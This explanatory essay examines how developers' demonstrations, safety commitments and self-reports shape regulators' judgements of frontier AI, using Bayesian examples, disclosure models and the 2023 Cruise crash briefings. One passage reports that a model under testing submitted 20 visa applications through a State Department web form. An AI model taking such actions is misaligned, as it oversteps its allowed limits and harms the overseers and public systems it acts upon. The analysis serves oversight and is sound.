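# How developer-sponsored demonstrations and self-reported safety commitments shape regulators' judgements

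## What regulators cannot see for themselves

Regulators of aircraft, cars, medicines or mines rarely know a product as well as the company that makes it. They learn much of what they believe about its safety from the company's demonstrations, briefings, guided visits, published promises and test results. Artificial intelligence is the newest case. A handful of companies, called developers, train the most capable models, known as frontier models, and the regulators who make, apply or enforce rules for those models often have nobody else to ask. How far regulators should let a developer's account shape their judgement depends first on what they could find out without it.

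### What only the developer holds

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, policymakers would lack vital facts even if scientists understood AI far better than they do. Developers know which data they used for training, what safety problems arose during development and how a model performed on internal tests, but they keep much of this private. Failed tests matter most, because an outsider who reads a published result cannot tell how many other tests the developer ran or how they turned out.

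Even with a copy of the model, regulators would know less about it than its developer does. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), which deals with disputes over AI systems, lists seven things that developers have and their opponents lack. One is the model itself, which anyone with access can test on inputs they choose. The others include the training data, internal documents that record design decisions, logs of how the system behaves in use, and the computing power and software tools needed for serious analysis.

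Officials may not know that there is anything to ask about when a company uses a system only in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which whether a law covers a system depends on facts such as the computing power used to train it, its capabilities and its uses, but the regulator cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. New York's frontier AI law partly solves this by requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. California's law has no such register, so officials must work out for themselves which companies it covers.

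Technical expertise is just as unevenly spread. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a former congressional staffer compares arguing with AI companies over technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the other side produces the numbers and knows them better. Some technical posts in government also depend on company money because they have no public funding.

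The main public bodies that judge frontier AI today are few. (The American names are new: a recent executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov noted in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* (2026).)

- In the EU, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act.
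- In the UK, the AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests frontier models but does not license them.
- In the US, CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) tests models and drafts voluntary guidance; it is part of the federal standards agency, NIST.
- At the White House, a task force named the Super Intelligence Force has since October 2026 demanded incident reports from AI companies.
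- California and New York have laws that oblige large developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models.

Their legal powers to test and inspect differ widely.

### Four channels

These bodies learn most of what they know about a particular model in one of four ways. Demonstrations and briefings are the most familiar. A policy expert at a UK think tank told Wei and colleagues that AI companies host workshops and presentations for policymakers, and that these help determine which AI harms and risks policymakers consider important.

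There is much less public record of site visits in AI. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, include them in their lists of mechanisms of industry influence. On a visit to an AI company, officials would tour an office or a data centre, meet the safety team and perhaps watch a test the company had chosen.

Safety commitments are public promises about future conduct that no law requires. In 2023, the US developer Anthropic published one called the Responsible Scaling Policy. It is a safety framework, a company's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

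Self-reports are a developer's own statements about its test results, incidents or compliance that nobody independent has checked. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications during testing, one in May and 19 in August, through a public form on the department's website. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that a department official said it had processed none of them and that its systems were intact. The assurance that the activity had stopped came from Anthropic. Nothing in Aydogan's account suggests that the department had noticed the applications before Anthropic reported them.

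### Two beliefs

Developers' demonstrations and safety commitments affect what officials believe about both the product and the company, and the two beliefs are easy to confuse. A regulator convinced that a model is safe enough approves it, or leaves it on the market with few conditions. Believing that the company is cooperative, and will disclose and fix problems without being forced to, leads regulators to inspect it less often and take more of its paperwork on trust, and leads legislators to see less need for a new law.

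In the case of the visa applications, Anthropic's disclosure reflected badly on the model but, on its face, well on the company. Even so, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the administration became more active after the disclosure. It declared notification and repair of such incidents mandatory for every AI company, though its statement named no penalty for failing to comply. A week later, CAISSI and two federal security agencies published guidance on incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the guidance asks companies to meet any legal reporting duties they have and to share the AI-specific details voluntarily, so the agencies still depend on companies' willingness to provide those details.

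Regulators risk misjudging a model when they rely on their opinion of its developer. A sincere developer can run weak tests, believe the results and pass on a false assurance, while a secretive one may have a sound model. Trust that a company earned on one occasion may also carry over to a later model that no official has examined.

Companies have reason to encourage both beliefs. A leader at a US technology policy think tank told Wei and colleagues that firms selectively share examples of responsible use, partly to "demonstrate a reduced need for regulatory intervention". Other interviewees worried that published commitments set the agenda for later regulation. Wei and colleagues also caution that self-regulation can often be beneficial, and that a company that joins a voluntary commitment may well be sincere.

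### Why officials rely on companies anyway

Much of this reliance is sensible, because regulators cannot easily test a frontier model for themselves. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, 2026) draws a contrast with cars, which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes into walls with dummies inside, analysing the results and sharing them with the public. A frontier model usually sits on its developer's servers, outsiders can see it before release only by invitation, and a newer version may replace it before a slow review has ended. Most public bodies cannot afford to train a copy for study.

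Staff and money are also short. The Associated Press found that CAISI has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and that in November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared this would soften findings about the industry, while others thought it might bring the centre more prominence and funding. Outsiders will struggle to judge which is happening. By September the White House had not released the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

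Governments may need a company's help even to develop their own tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, a private firm, released 600 chemistry questions that it had developed in partnership with CAISSI to measure how much models help with work that could serve good or harmful ends. Its policy chief told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that governments need their own tests because models learn the widely circulated ones. He was speaking for the firm that had built the new test, but the argument doesn't depend on his word, because a good score on questions a model has already seen is little evidence of how it will behave on new ones.

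Developers also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that they may withhold details of their training data to protect intellectual property, keep a competitive advantage and make models more secure. An official who demanded full disclosure could create a new risk, because a leak from a government office would do as much damage as one from the company.

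Regulators seldom have to choose between trusting a developer and ignoring it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopts the approach "trust but verify", which is reasonable, but a regulator without the staff or access to verify a developer's claims can only take them on trust.

### When dependence becomes capture

Critics of the industry's influence often speak of regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues, drawing on earlier social science, define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest because industry influenced policymakers. Under this definition, bad policy that no company sought is not capture, nor is lobbying that leads to a good rule or to no change. An agency that takes most of its facts from a developer but reaches a sound decision is dependent on the developer but not captured.

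Wider definitions blur that last distinction. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines capture in the broad sense as the process by which special interests affect any kind of state intervention. Under that definition, a company that corrects a factual error in a draft rule is engaging in a small degree of capture. The narrower definition is more useful for judging demonstrations and self-reports because it allows for information that is both self-interested and true. Officials often receive expertise and self-interested arguments together. One interviewee of Wei and colleagues recalled a congressional hearing at which former senior officials, by then working for a cryptocurrency exchange, gave lawmakers real expertise along with points that suited their employer.

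An agency that depends on developers for information can be captured even if no one bribes it or lies to it. If it cannot check what it hears, and hears mostly the favourable part, it may adopt a rule that is too weak while everyone involved believes they have acted properly. Most interviewees feared weak rules. In the classic theory of capture, which goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971, established firms seek strict rules to keep rivals out, but only three interviewees raised the use of AI policy to affect competition.

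The narrow definition is hard to apply because one must first say what the public interest required before calling a policy captured, and people disagree about that. When Wei and colleagues asked what AI regulation should achieve, they collected 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, far more than any other goal. Dependence is easier to establish, since one only has to ask where an agency's information came from.

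### What two studies of AI policy can show

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with policy experts at universities and think tanks. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each participant a table of ways industry can influence policy, then asked which mattered most in AI and requested examples. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Information management, which includes withholding important facts and releasing flattering ones, came up in nine. One example was how little OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 compared with earlier models. Cultural capture through status, meaning the influence of technical prestige and social standing on officials, came up in seven.

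These figures show that well-placed observers recognise the mechanisms and can give instances, but not how often a mechanism operates or how well it works. The sample was small and not random, the table prompted the answers, and the questions covered only harmful influence. Only two interviews were with people listed as from government, both from Congress, so much of the testimony about what sways officials is second-hand. Most interviewees also did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured. The interviews took place in early 2024, before any rules on general-purpose AI were in force in the US, the UK or the EU.

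Birhane and colleagues worked from news coverage instead. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, including private meetings with officials, playing down risks, and "ethics washing", their term for posing as a guardian of safety or transparency without meaningful action. They then counted 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 articles. Seventy-five of the articles came from Reuters and dated from the months around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. The other 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum.

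The results depended heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles they collected themselves and in 3% of the Reuters sample. The labels were also hard to apply. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped the labels they could not agree on, which makes the final list tidier but does not make the categories any clearer to the next reader.

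The 249 instances are reports of tactics. An article about failed lobbying could count as readily as one about successful lobbying, so the total does not show how many policies were captured, as Wei and colleagues define capture. Birhane and colleagues make no causal claim and say that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat the matter as an emergency goes further than the counts support. News coverage also misses confidential discussions, and private briefings that go smoothly are seldom reported. Interviews can uncover some of this, but neither team followed officials before and after a briefing, so neither can say how much a company's account changed officials' views of a product.

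## How far evidence chosen by a developer should change a regulator's mind

When a developer reports a good result, the weight a regulator should give it depends on how likely that report was if the product is safe and how likely it was if the product is not. A developer that chooses which results to show changes both probabilities, even if every result it shows is true.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

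Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the probability that a product is safe with the probability that it is unsafe, so a belief of 50% means odds of 1 to 1 and a belief of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. The regulator multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the product is safe than if it is not:

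odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the belief where it was, however impressive the evidence looks.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is safe. A safe model would pass a certain kind of task 95% of the time and an unsafe one 60% of the time. The regulator picks one such task and the model passes. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58, so the belief rises only to about 61%, because most unsafe models would have passed too. If the regulator picks ten separate tasks and the model passes them all, the ratio is (0.95/0.60)^10, or about 99, and the belief rises to about 99%. A failure counts for more than a pass in this example. Its ratio is 0.05/0.40, or one-eighth, which lowers the belief from 50% to 11%, and the model would need five passes to make up for it.

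Suppose instead that the developer makes ten attempts in private and shows the regulator one success. A safe model would almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts, but so would an unsafe one, which would fail all ten only about one time in 10,000. The likelihood ratio is barely above 1, so the regulator's belief that the model is safe should stay at about 50%, even though the success may look exactly like the one that raised it to 61%.

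| What the regulator sees | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| One pass on a task the regulator picked | 1.58 | 61% |
| Ten passes on tasks the regulator picked | 99 | 99% |
| One failure on a task the regulator picked | 0.125 | 11% |
| One success the developer picked from two hidden attempts | 1.19 | 54% |
| One success the developer picked from ten hidden attempts | 1.0001 | 50% |
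| Five successes the developer picked from ten hidden attempts | 1.20 | 55% |

Even one discarded attempt makes a success much less valuable as evidence. Showing more successes helps only a little if the developer still chooses them. Five passes on the regulator's own tasks would raise the regulator's belief to 91%, while five passes that the developer selected from ten would raise it to only 55%. A regulator who thinks the developer is equally likely to have made one attempt or ten should move to about 55% after seeing a single success.

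The example depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the ten tasks are independent, but ten variations on one task may give the regulator little more evidence than one would. The second is that the regulator knows how often an unsafe model passes, which for frontier AI is usually a guess. If the true figure were 90% instead of 60%, ten passes on the regulator's own tasks would raise the regulator's belief that the model is safe only to 63%. Having the regulator choose the tasks is of limited use if unsafe models pass them nearly as often as safe ones do.

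### What a clean record can rule out

Many of the failures that most worry regulators are rare, so a short run of successes is very weak evidence that a model avoids them. Suppose a model completes 20 trials without a dangerous failure. If it fails dangerously in a proportion *p* of all cases, the chance of 20 clean trials is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 14%. Twenty clean trials therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 14%. A model that failed dangerously one time in 20 would still have a 36% chance of a clean record.

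If a series of trials produces no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the highest failure rate that the trials can't rule out. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even that may be too few for a model with many users. A model that answered a million requests a day and failed dangerously once in 100,000 would fail dangerously ten times a day, yet a demonstration of 20 requests would have only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of revealing a failure.

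The bound also holds only if the trials resemble real use and the developer reports all of them to the regulator. A developer that runs 200 trials and reports only 20 clean ones has not shown that the bound holds. Neither has one that finds a failure, corrects the model on that case and then runs the case again.

### When silence counts as bad news

A regulator might try to counter selective disclosure by assuming the worst about whatever a developer leaves out. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave the example of a salesman whose customers expect any information he withholds about a product to be unfavourable. The economist Sanford Grossman made a similar argument the same year. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that both models assume speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, because their claims are verifiable.

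Suppose every developer has a whole-number safety score from 0 to 10, with each score equally common, and can publish it or keep it private. If regulators assumed that silent developers averaged 5, every developer scoring above 5 would publish. The remaining silent developers would average 2.5, so those scoring 3, 4 or 5 would do better to publish too. That would leave scores of 0, 1 and 2, which average 1, so developers scoring 2 would publish next. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only developers scoring 0 have reason to stay silent, and regulators can infer their score from their silence.

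In the worked example, a regulator who knew there had been ten attempts but saw only one success would treat the other nine as failures. Their confidence that the model is safe would fall almost to zero, so any developer with a better record would quickly disclose it, even if the regulator had no power to compel disclosure.

This result depends on several conditions. Developers must be able to prove what they disclose without much difficulty or expense, and everyone must agree on which findings are good. The regulator must know that the developer has the information, and the developer must expect the regulator to be suspicious of silence. Frontier AI often fails to meet these conditions, not least because a developer with bad findings to hide can give the same legitimate reasons for secrecy as any other developer.

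A regulator may also not know whether a test took place. Suppose that the developer in the worked example had a 50% chance of running one test, and would report a pass but not a failure. Silence could then mean either a failure or no test, so it should lower the regulator's belief from 50% to about 43%, whereas a known failure would lower it to 11%. A developer that failed the test can therefore limit the loss of confidence by staying silent. The same problem arises with events, as when the self-driving car company Cruise briefed officials on a 2023 crash without pointing out that its car had dragged the injured pedestrian.

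### How people read silence in the laboratory

Unravelling can also fail because people trust silence too much. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple laboratory game. A sender held private information and chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act on what the sender had or had not disclosed. The researchers also recorded what senders expected receivers to do and what receivers believed.

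Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act. Those expectations were right on average, so senders were not withholding bad news because they wrongly believed it would work. Receivers acted broadly in line with their stated beliefs, but many were not sceptical enough about what they had not been shown, so their mistake seems to have been in what they inferred from silence.

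This is enough to stop the unravelling. In the earlier example of developers with scores from 0 to 10, if regulators take silence to mean a 4, every developer with a score of 0 to 3 gains by staying silent. Their true average is 1.5, so the regulators overrate them by 2.5 points on average, and the developers have no reason to correct the mistake.

Jin and colleagues found this excessive trust when receivers did not get repeated feedback. This makes the experiment more relevant to regulators, who may learn only years later what a company left out, or never learn it. But officials, unlike players in a simple game, can question the company and consult people who know the industry, so the size of the error in the laboratory is a poor guide to its size in a government office. The experiment still undermines the idea that people automatically allow for what a self-interested party leaves out,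 and it gives regulators a reason to record what they asked for and did not receive.

### Talk that costs nothing

A regulator often has only a developer's word. Economists call a statement such as "we take safety seriously" cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or breaking it. If both safe and unsafe developers would make the statement, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the regulator should ignore it.

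Cheap talk can still carry information when the two sides want roughly the same thing. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender who can say anything to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. The sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected incorrect statements in the proof, but the theorem held.

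A standard version of the model shows why the message has to be vague. Suppose that a system's true safety is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and that the regulator wants to give the developer a matching amount of freedom. The developer wants 10 points more than that. It cannot credibly report the exact figure, because it would always add 10 and the regulator would learn to subtract 10. But it can credibly say whether the figure is above or below 30. The regulator then chooses the midpoint of the reported range, which is 15 for "below" and 65 for "above". A developer whose true figure is 20 wants 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, and one whose true figure is 50 wants 60, which is closer to 65, so both tell the truth.

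If the developer wanted only 2 points more than the regulator, it could credibly distinguish up to five ranges. If it wanted at least 25 points more, none of its messages would be credible and the regulator would learn nothing from them.

In the model, the regulator understands the developer's bias and neither side can check the message later. Frontier AI developers share some interests with the public, since a disaster would hurt them too. A regulator may therefore have reason to believe a developer that says an AI model is too dangerous to release, because a company that only wanted to sell it would not say so. The regulator has much less reason to believe an assurance that an AI model is safe enough to release, since the interests of the company and the public differ most when a release is both profitable and risky. A company may also admit small failures to look cooperative, so such an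 admission is weak evidence that it would report a worse failure.

### Promises that a careless firm would avoid

A statement is more informative if it would be harder to make falsely. The economist Michael Spence built the classic model of this in 1973, using education as his example. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) summarises it as a model in which a high level of education is easier to acquire the more able a person is. Employers can therefore learn something about ability from a qualification even if the course taught nothing useful.

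A safety commitment helps a regulator tell careful developers from careless ones if it would cost a careless developer more to make. Expense alone is not enough. If both kinds of developer would spend the same sum on writing a long safety framework, and both would think the good publicity worth the money, the framework does not help a regulator tell them apart.

Suppose a developer promises to pay a penalty if its model fails a task chosen by the regulator, and in return gets lighter oversight worth $10 million. In the worked example, a safe model fails 5% of the time and an unsafe one 40% of the time. With a penalty of $100 million, the developer expects to pay $5 million if its model is safe and $40 million if it is unsafe, so it gains from the promise only if the model is safe. The same is true of any penalty between $25 million and $200 million. A smaller penalty would not deter a developer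 with an unsafe model, and a larger one would also deter a developer with a safe model.

The example assumes that developers know whether their models are safe. A developer that sincerely but wrongly thinks its model is safe will make the promise too, so the promise is better evidence of the developer's confidence than of the model's safety. The example also assumes that the developer will have to pay the penalty. Most AI safety commitments have no such penalty, and the main consequence of breaking one is largely damage to the company's reputation, which is why the record of kept and broken promises matters. If that damage would be small, the promise is weak evidence.

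### When the developer designs the test

Requiring a developer to report every result honestly does not protect regulators if the developer designs the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow show this with the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the full outcome to a judge. The same reasoning applies to a developer and a regulator.

In a hypothetical set of 100 models, 30 are safe and 70 are unsafe, but nobody knows which. The regulator initially gives each model a 30% chance of being safe, and approves a model if that estimate reaches 50%. It would approve none without a test and 30 with a perfect test.

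The developer does better with an imperfect test that passes all the safe models and three-sevenths of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 models, 30 safe ones and 30 unsafe ones pass. The regulator therefore believes that a model that passes has exactly a 50% chance of being safe, and approves it. The developer wins approval 60% of the time, even though the regulator knew beforehand that 70% of the models were unsafe. The other 40 models fail, and the regulator knows they are all unsafe. In odds form, the prior odds of safety are 3 to 7, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, and the resulting odds are 1 to 1.

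No other test could get a rational regulator to approve more models. The regulator approves a model only if a pass makes it at least 50% likely to be safe, so at least half of the approved models must be safe. There are only 30 safe models, so the regulator can approve at most 60. The developer's test reaches this limit by passing all 30 safe models and 30 unsafe ones.

The developer's test does not make the regulator's decisions more accurate overall. If the regulator had rejected all 100 models without a test, it would have been right about 70 of them. With the test, it rightly approves 30 and rightly rejects 40, so it is again right about 70. The difference is that 30 safe and 30 unsafe models are now on the market.

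This result depends on the strong assumptions that both sides start with the same belief, the regulator knows exactly how the test works, and the developer reports the outcome truthfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that assuming truthful reporting is less restrictive than it looks, because the outcome is the same if developers can conceal results but can make only verifiable claims, as long as the regulator knows which test they ran. They suggest drug trials as a reasonable fit, since companies must submit the design to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they begin. AI tests fit less well, because a regulator may learn about a test only from the developer's account of it. A regulator who mistakes an easy test for a hard one could approve more than 60 of the models.

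The arithmetic also suggests two defences. The first is for the regulator to set a higher threshold. If it approved only at 90%, at most 33 of the 100 models could pass, and the developer's best test would have to catch all but about three of the unsafe ones. This works only if the regulator would really refuse a model that it thought 80% likely to be safe. The second is for the regulator to gather a little evidence itself. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that even a small amount of extra information after a favourable result would help the judge, because the prosecutor's test leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting. In the worked example, a regulator at 50% who adds one task of its own moves up to 61% after a pass or down to 11% after a failure. It can then reject the models that fail, which the developer's test had given it no reason to do.

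Developers gain from designing tests in this way partly because approval is all or nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow also model a lobbyist who commissions a study to influence a politician who can choose any policy on a sliding scale. The lobbyist pays for either a study that reveals everything or no study, depending on how much its preferred policy changes with the facts. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that this does not match the common finding that industry-funded studies favour the industry. Possible explanations are that the audience is not fully rational, that lobbyists can distort results afterwards, or that real incentives differ from those in the model.

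### When the developer decides when to stop

A developer can gain a similar advantage from a fair test by choosing when to stop. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) studies a company that pays for research bit by bit, publishes every result as it arrives, and profits from approval whether or not the product is good. The company stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough for the regulator to approve. It also gives up if the results are so bad that further research would probably cost more than the company could gain.

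A regulator that is 30% confident a model is safe, and will approve it at 50%, sees it pass two tasks from the worked example in a row. This raises the regulator's confidence to 52%, so the developer stops testing and asks for approval. An unsafe model has a 36% chance of passing both tasks. A third task would catch 40% of the unsafe models that passed the first two, but the developer has nothing to gain by running it. All the evidence is genuine and public, but the developer decided how much of it to produce. Henry and Ottaviani show that as research becomes cheap and delay harmless to the company, the company does as well as if it could design any test it liked.

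They compare three ways of organising approval, which they match to the history of American drug regulation:

- In the early twentieth century, drug companies largely decided for themselves when to start selling, and doctors and patients could accept or refuse a drug on the evidence available but could not demand more.
- After about 106 people died from a medicine containing a toxic solvent, a 1938 law required companies to submit safety data before selling a drug, and the FDA gradually gained the power to ask for more.
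- A 1962 law, passed after the drug thalidomide had caused thousands of severe birth defects abroad, led to a system in which the FDA can be seen as committing itself to a standard before research begins.

When a regulator can ask for more evidence, approval becomes harder to get. The regulator asks for a lot of research because it doesn't pay for it, and the higher standard leads companies to abandon some products sooner. The regulator does better by announcing a fixed standard in advance, somewhat lower than the one it would otherwise hold out for, because the company then keeps testing for longer when early results are poor. In the model, both the regulator and the company are at least as well off with the fixed standard as with an open one.

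Which arrangement is best for society depends on how much research costs and how much harm delay does. If both are negligible, a standard fixed in advance leads to full information and no mistakes, while leaving the company in control lets through too many harmful products. When research is expensive or delay does serious harm, the ranking largely reverses, because a strict regulator blocks or discourages too many good products. Henry and Ottaviani find that society may then do better to let the company decide when to apply. Their measure of society's welfare includes the company's profits.

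AI regulation in the US and the UK is closest to the earliest of the three arrangements, since the state testing institutes there can examine a model but cannot require further tests before its release. Many AI tests are automatic and much cheaper than a clinical trial, which strengthens the case for a standard fixed in advance. However, developers race one another to release new models and may lose a good deal by waiting a few months. In the drug model, approval is also irreversible. Approving an AI model too early may do less lasting harm if it runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can withdraw it, but the developer cannot recall a model it has released for anyone to download.

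Regulators could also learn more by asking how much testing a company did. Henry and Ottaviani note that their results hold even if the company sees the research privately and can choose what to disclose, provided that its disclosures are verifiable and the regulator can observe how long the research lasted. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent would be a complete record of test runs, including when each began and whether the developer finished it. Without the results, such a record would not show that a model was safe, but the regulator could learn from it whether the successful run the developer presented was the only attempt or one of ten.

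## Demonstrations and briefings

Before officials watch a demonstration, the developer has usually chosen who will attend, which version of the product they will see, what it will do, how often to rehearse, who will explain it and how long to leave for questions. Each choice may be reasonable, but it also limits what officials can learn.

### Making a demonstration

Suppose an AI company wants to show a legislative committee that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks. The company first chooses whom to invite. Committee staff may ask whether the model will write malicious software, while an experienced tester would ask what happens when someone splits the request into harmless-looking parts. If the company invites only the staff, nobody asks the tester's question, and the staff don't know it was left out. Inviting different groups to separate sessions also makes it harder for them to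 compare what they heard.

The company chooses which system to demonstrate. A model's behaviour depends on its version, its standing instructions and the filters that run alongside it, and a developer may prepare a special version for the demonstration. Without a record of the exact set-up, officials can't tell whether the system they saw is the one the public will use. They also learn little about any task the company left out. For example, a model that refuses one blunt request may still comply with a more polite one.

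Officials do not see the attempts discarded in rehearsal, so they cannot tell from a demonstration how often the system fails. When they face a screen full of text or several camera views, they will mostly look where the narrator points and may miss a problem elsewhere on the screen. They can ask only about what they noticed, and the company's representatives may not know the answer. A lobbyist, for example, may be unaware of a fault that the engineers discussed that morning.

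### The Cruise briefings

In October 2023 Cruise, the self-driving car company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), briefed several public bodies within a day of a serious crash. Cruise and GM then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to establish what Cruise employees had disclosed. Cruise filed the firm's report (Cruise, 2024) with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, so its report describes in unusual detail how a company prepares what it shows its regulators.

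On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian at a San Francisco junction, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car ran her over and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles per hour.

Early news reports blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan, and Cruise executives spent much of the night trying to correct them. At first their longest video was a 14-second clip that ended before the dragging. Soon after 1 a.m. the head of government affairs proposed that regulators first see a four-second cut showing only the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. A colleague asked for another cut ending as the pedestrian landed in front of the Cruise car. Neither yet knew about the dragging, and Quinn Emanuel found no sign that Cruise showed regulators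 either cut.

At 3:45 a.m. the engineer who would later present the video to officials told colleagues in a company chat channel that the car seemed to have moved with the pedestrian underneath it. Staff discussed this at a 6 a.m. meeting of more than 100 people. The full 45-second video, which combined nine camera views, reached staff at 6:28, and senior leaders discussed the dragging at 6:45. The briefings began after this, and some of the employees who gave them had already heard about the dragging.

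While preparing to meet the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, a Cruise lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team drafted an answer in case officials asked about it. They decided to play the full video, partly to avoid accusations of hiding something, and then wait for questions, which employees described as letting the video "speak for itself". But an engineer was playing it from his home computer, and three of the day's four video meetings had connection problems.

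| Officials | What happened on 3 October | When they got the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's transport adviser | The video played twice, with connection faults. Cruise did not mention the dragging. | The mayor's office made no further request |
| NHTSA | The video kept freezing or going blank. Cruise did not mention the dragging. | 3 October, 1:40 p.m. |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Highway Patrol | Most Cruise attendees recalled the full video playing with faults. The DMV recalled footage that ended at the first stop. | 13 October |
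| City transport agency, police and fire department | The video played properly several times. Officials asked about the movement and Cruise confirmed it. | They saw it in the meeting |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Cruise telephoned an analyst. Its employee said he offered to show the video, and the analyst swore that he did not. | 19 October |

Before the meeting, NHTSA had asked Cruise by email about the car's movements after the impact and whether its systems could tell that someone was trapped, which undermines one Cruise manager's later defence that the agency could have asked more questions. According to Cruise's notes, an official asked during the meeting whether the sensors could detect a trapped pedestrian, and the engineer said yes. Someone remarked that the last thing you would want to do was move with a person underneath. Attendees disagree about who said it first,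 but nobody from Cruise said that the car had done this. At the end, two officials said that the video was worth a thousand words, although they had not properly seen its most important part.

The DMV got the full video only after a further misunderstanding or evasion. On 10 October it requested footage from all nine cameras, starting a minute before the collision. Three days later Cruise showed the DMV a nine-minute video from only six cameras, without the low front views that showed the dragging most clearly. Officials objected that they had previously seen a different video, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second version the same day. On 16 October officials accused the company of misleading them.

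The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because, it said, the car's behaviour raised wider safety concerns and Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement. It is therefore unclear how much of the punishment was for the briefing alone. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned within weeks, and the company dismissed nine executives and cut almost a quarter of its workforce (Welch, 2024, *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*).

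For a company in Cruise's position, losing its permit was a far greater deterrent than any of the fines. Cruise paid the utilities commission $112,500, after first offering $75,000. According to Claims Journal (2024), this was the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it withheld information. SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024) adds that the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation and that Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports, and in November it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The three penalties came to about $2.1 million.

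### Concealment or bad judgement

Californian regulators believed that Cruise had concealed the dragging. The DMV wrote in its suspension order, attached to a ruling by the California Public Utilities Commission (2023), that the footage it saw had ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the later movement only from another agency. In the commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), a commissioner and a judge accused Cruise of misleading the commission for 15 days and objected to a company blog post that claimed Cruise had "proactively shared information". Under the commission's rules, a company can be guilty of misleading it by leaving out essential facts, even unintentionally.

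Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video less than three hours after their meeting and showed it to city officials that afternoon, which would make little sense if Cruise was trying to keep it from the DMV. The firm blamed the failure on poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a fixation on correcting the press. But it also heard second-hand that someone at the DMV meeting had said something like "we dodged a bullet", relieved that officials had missed the dragging.

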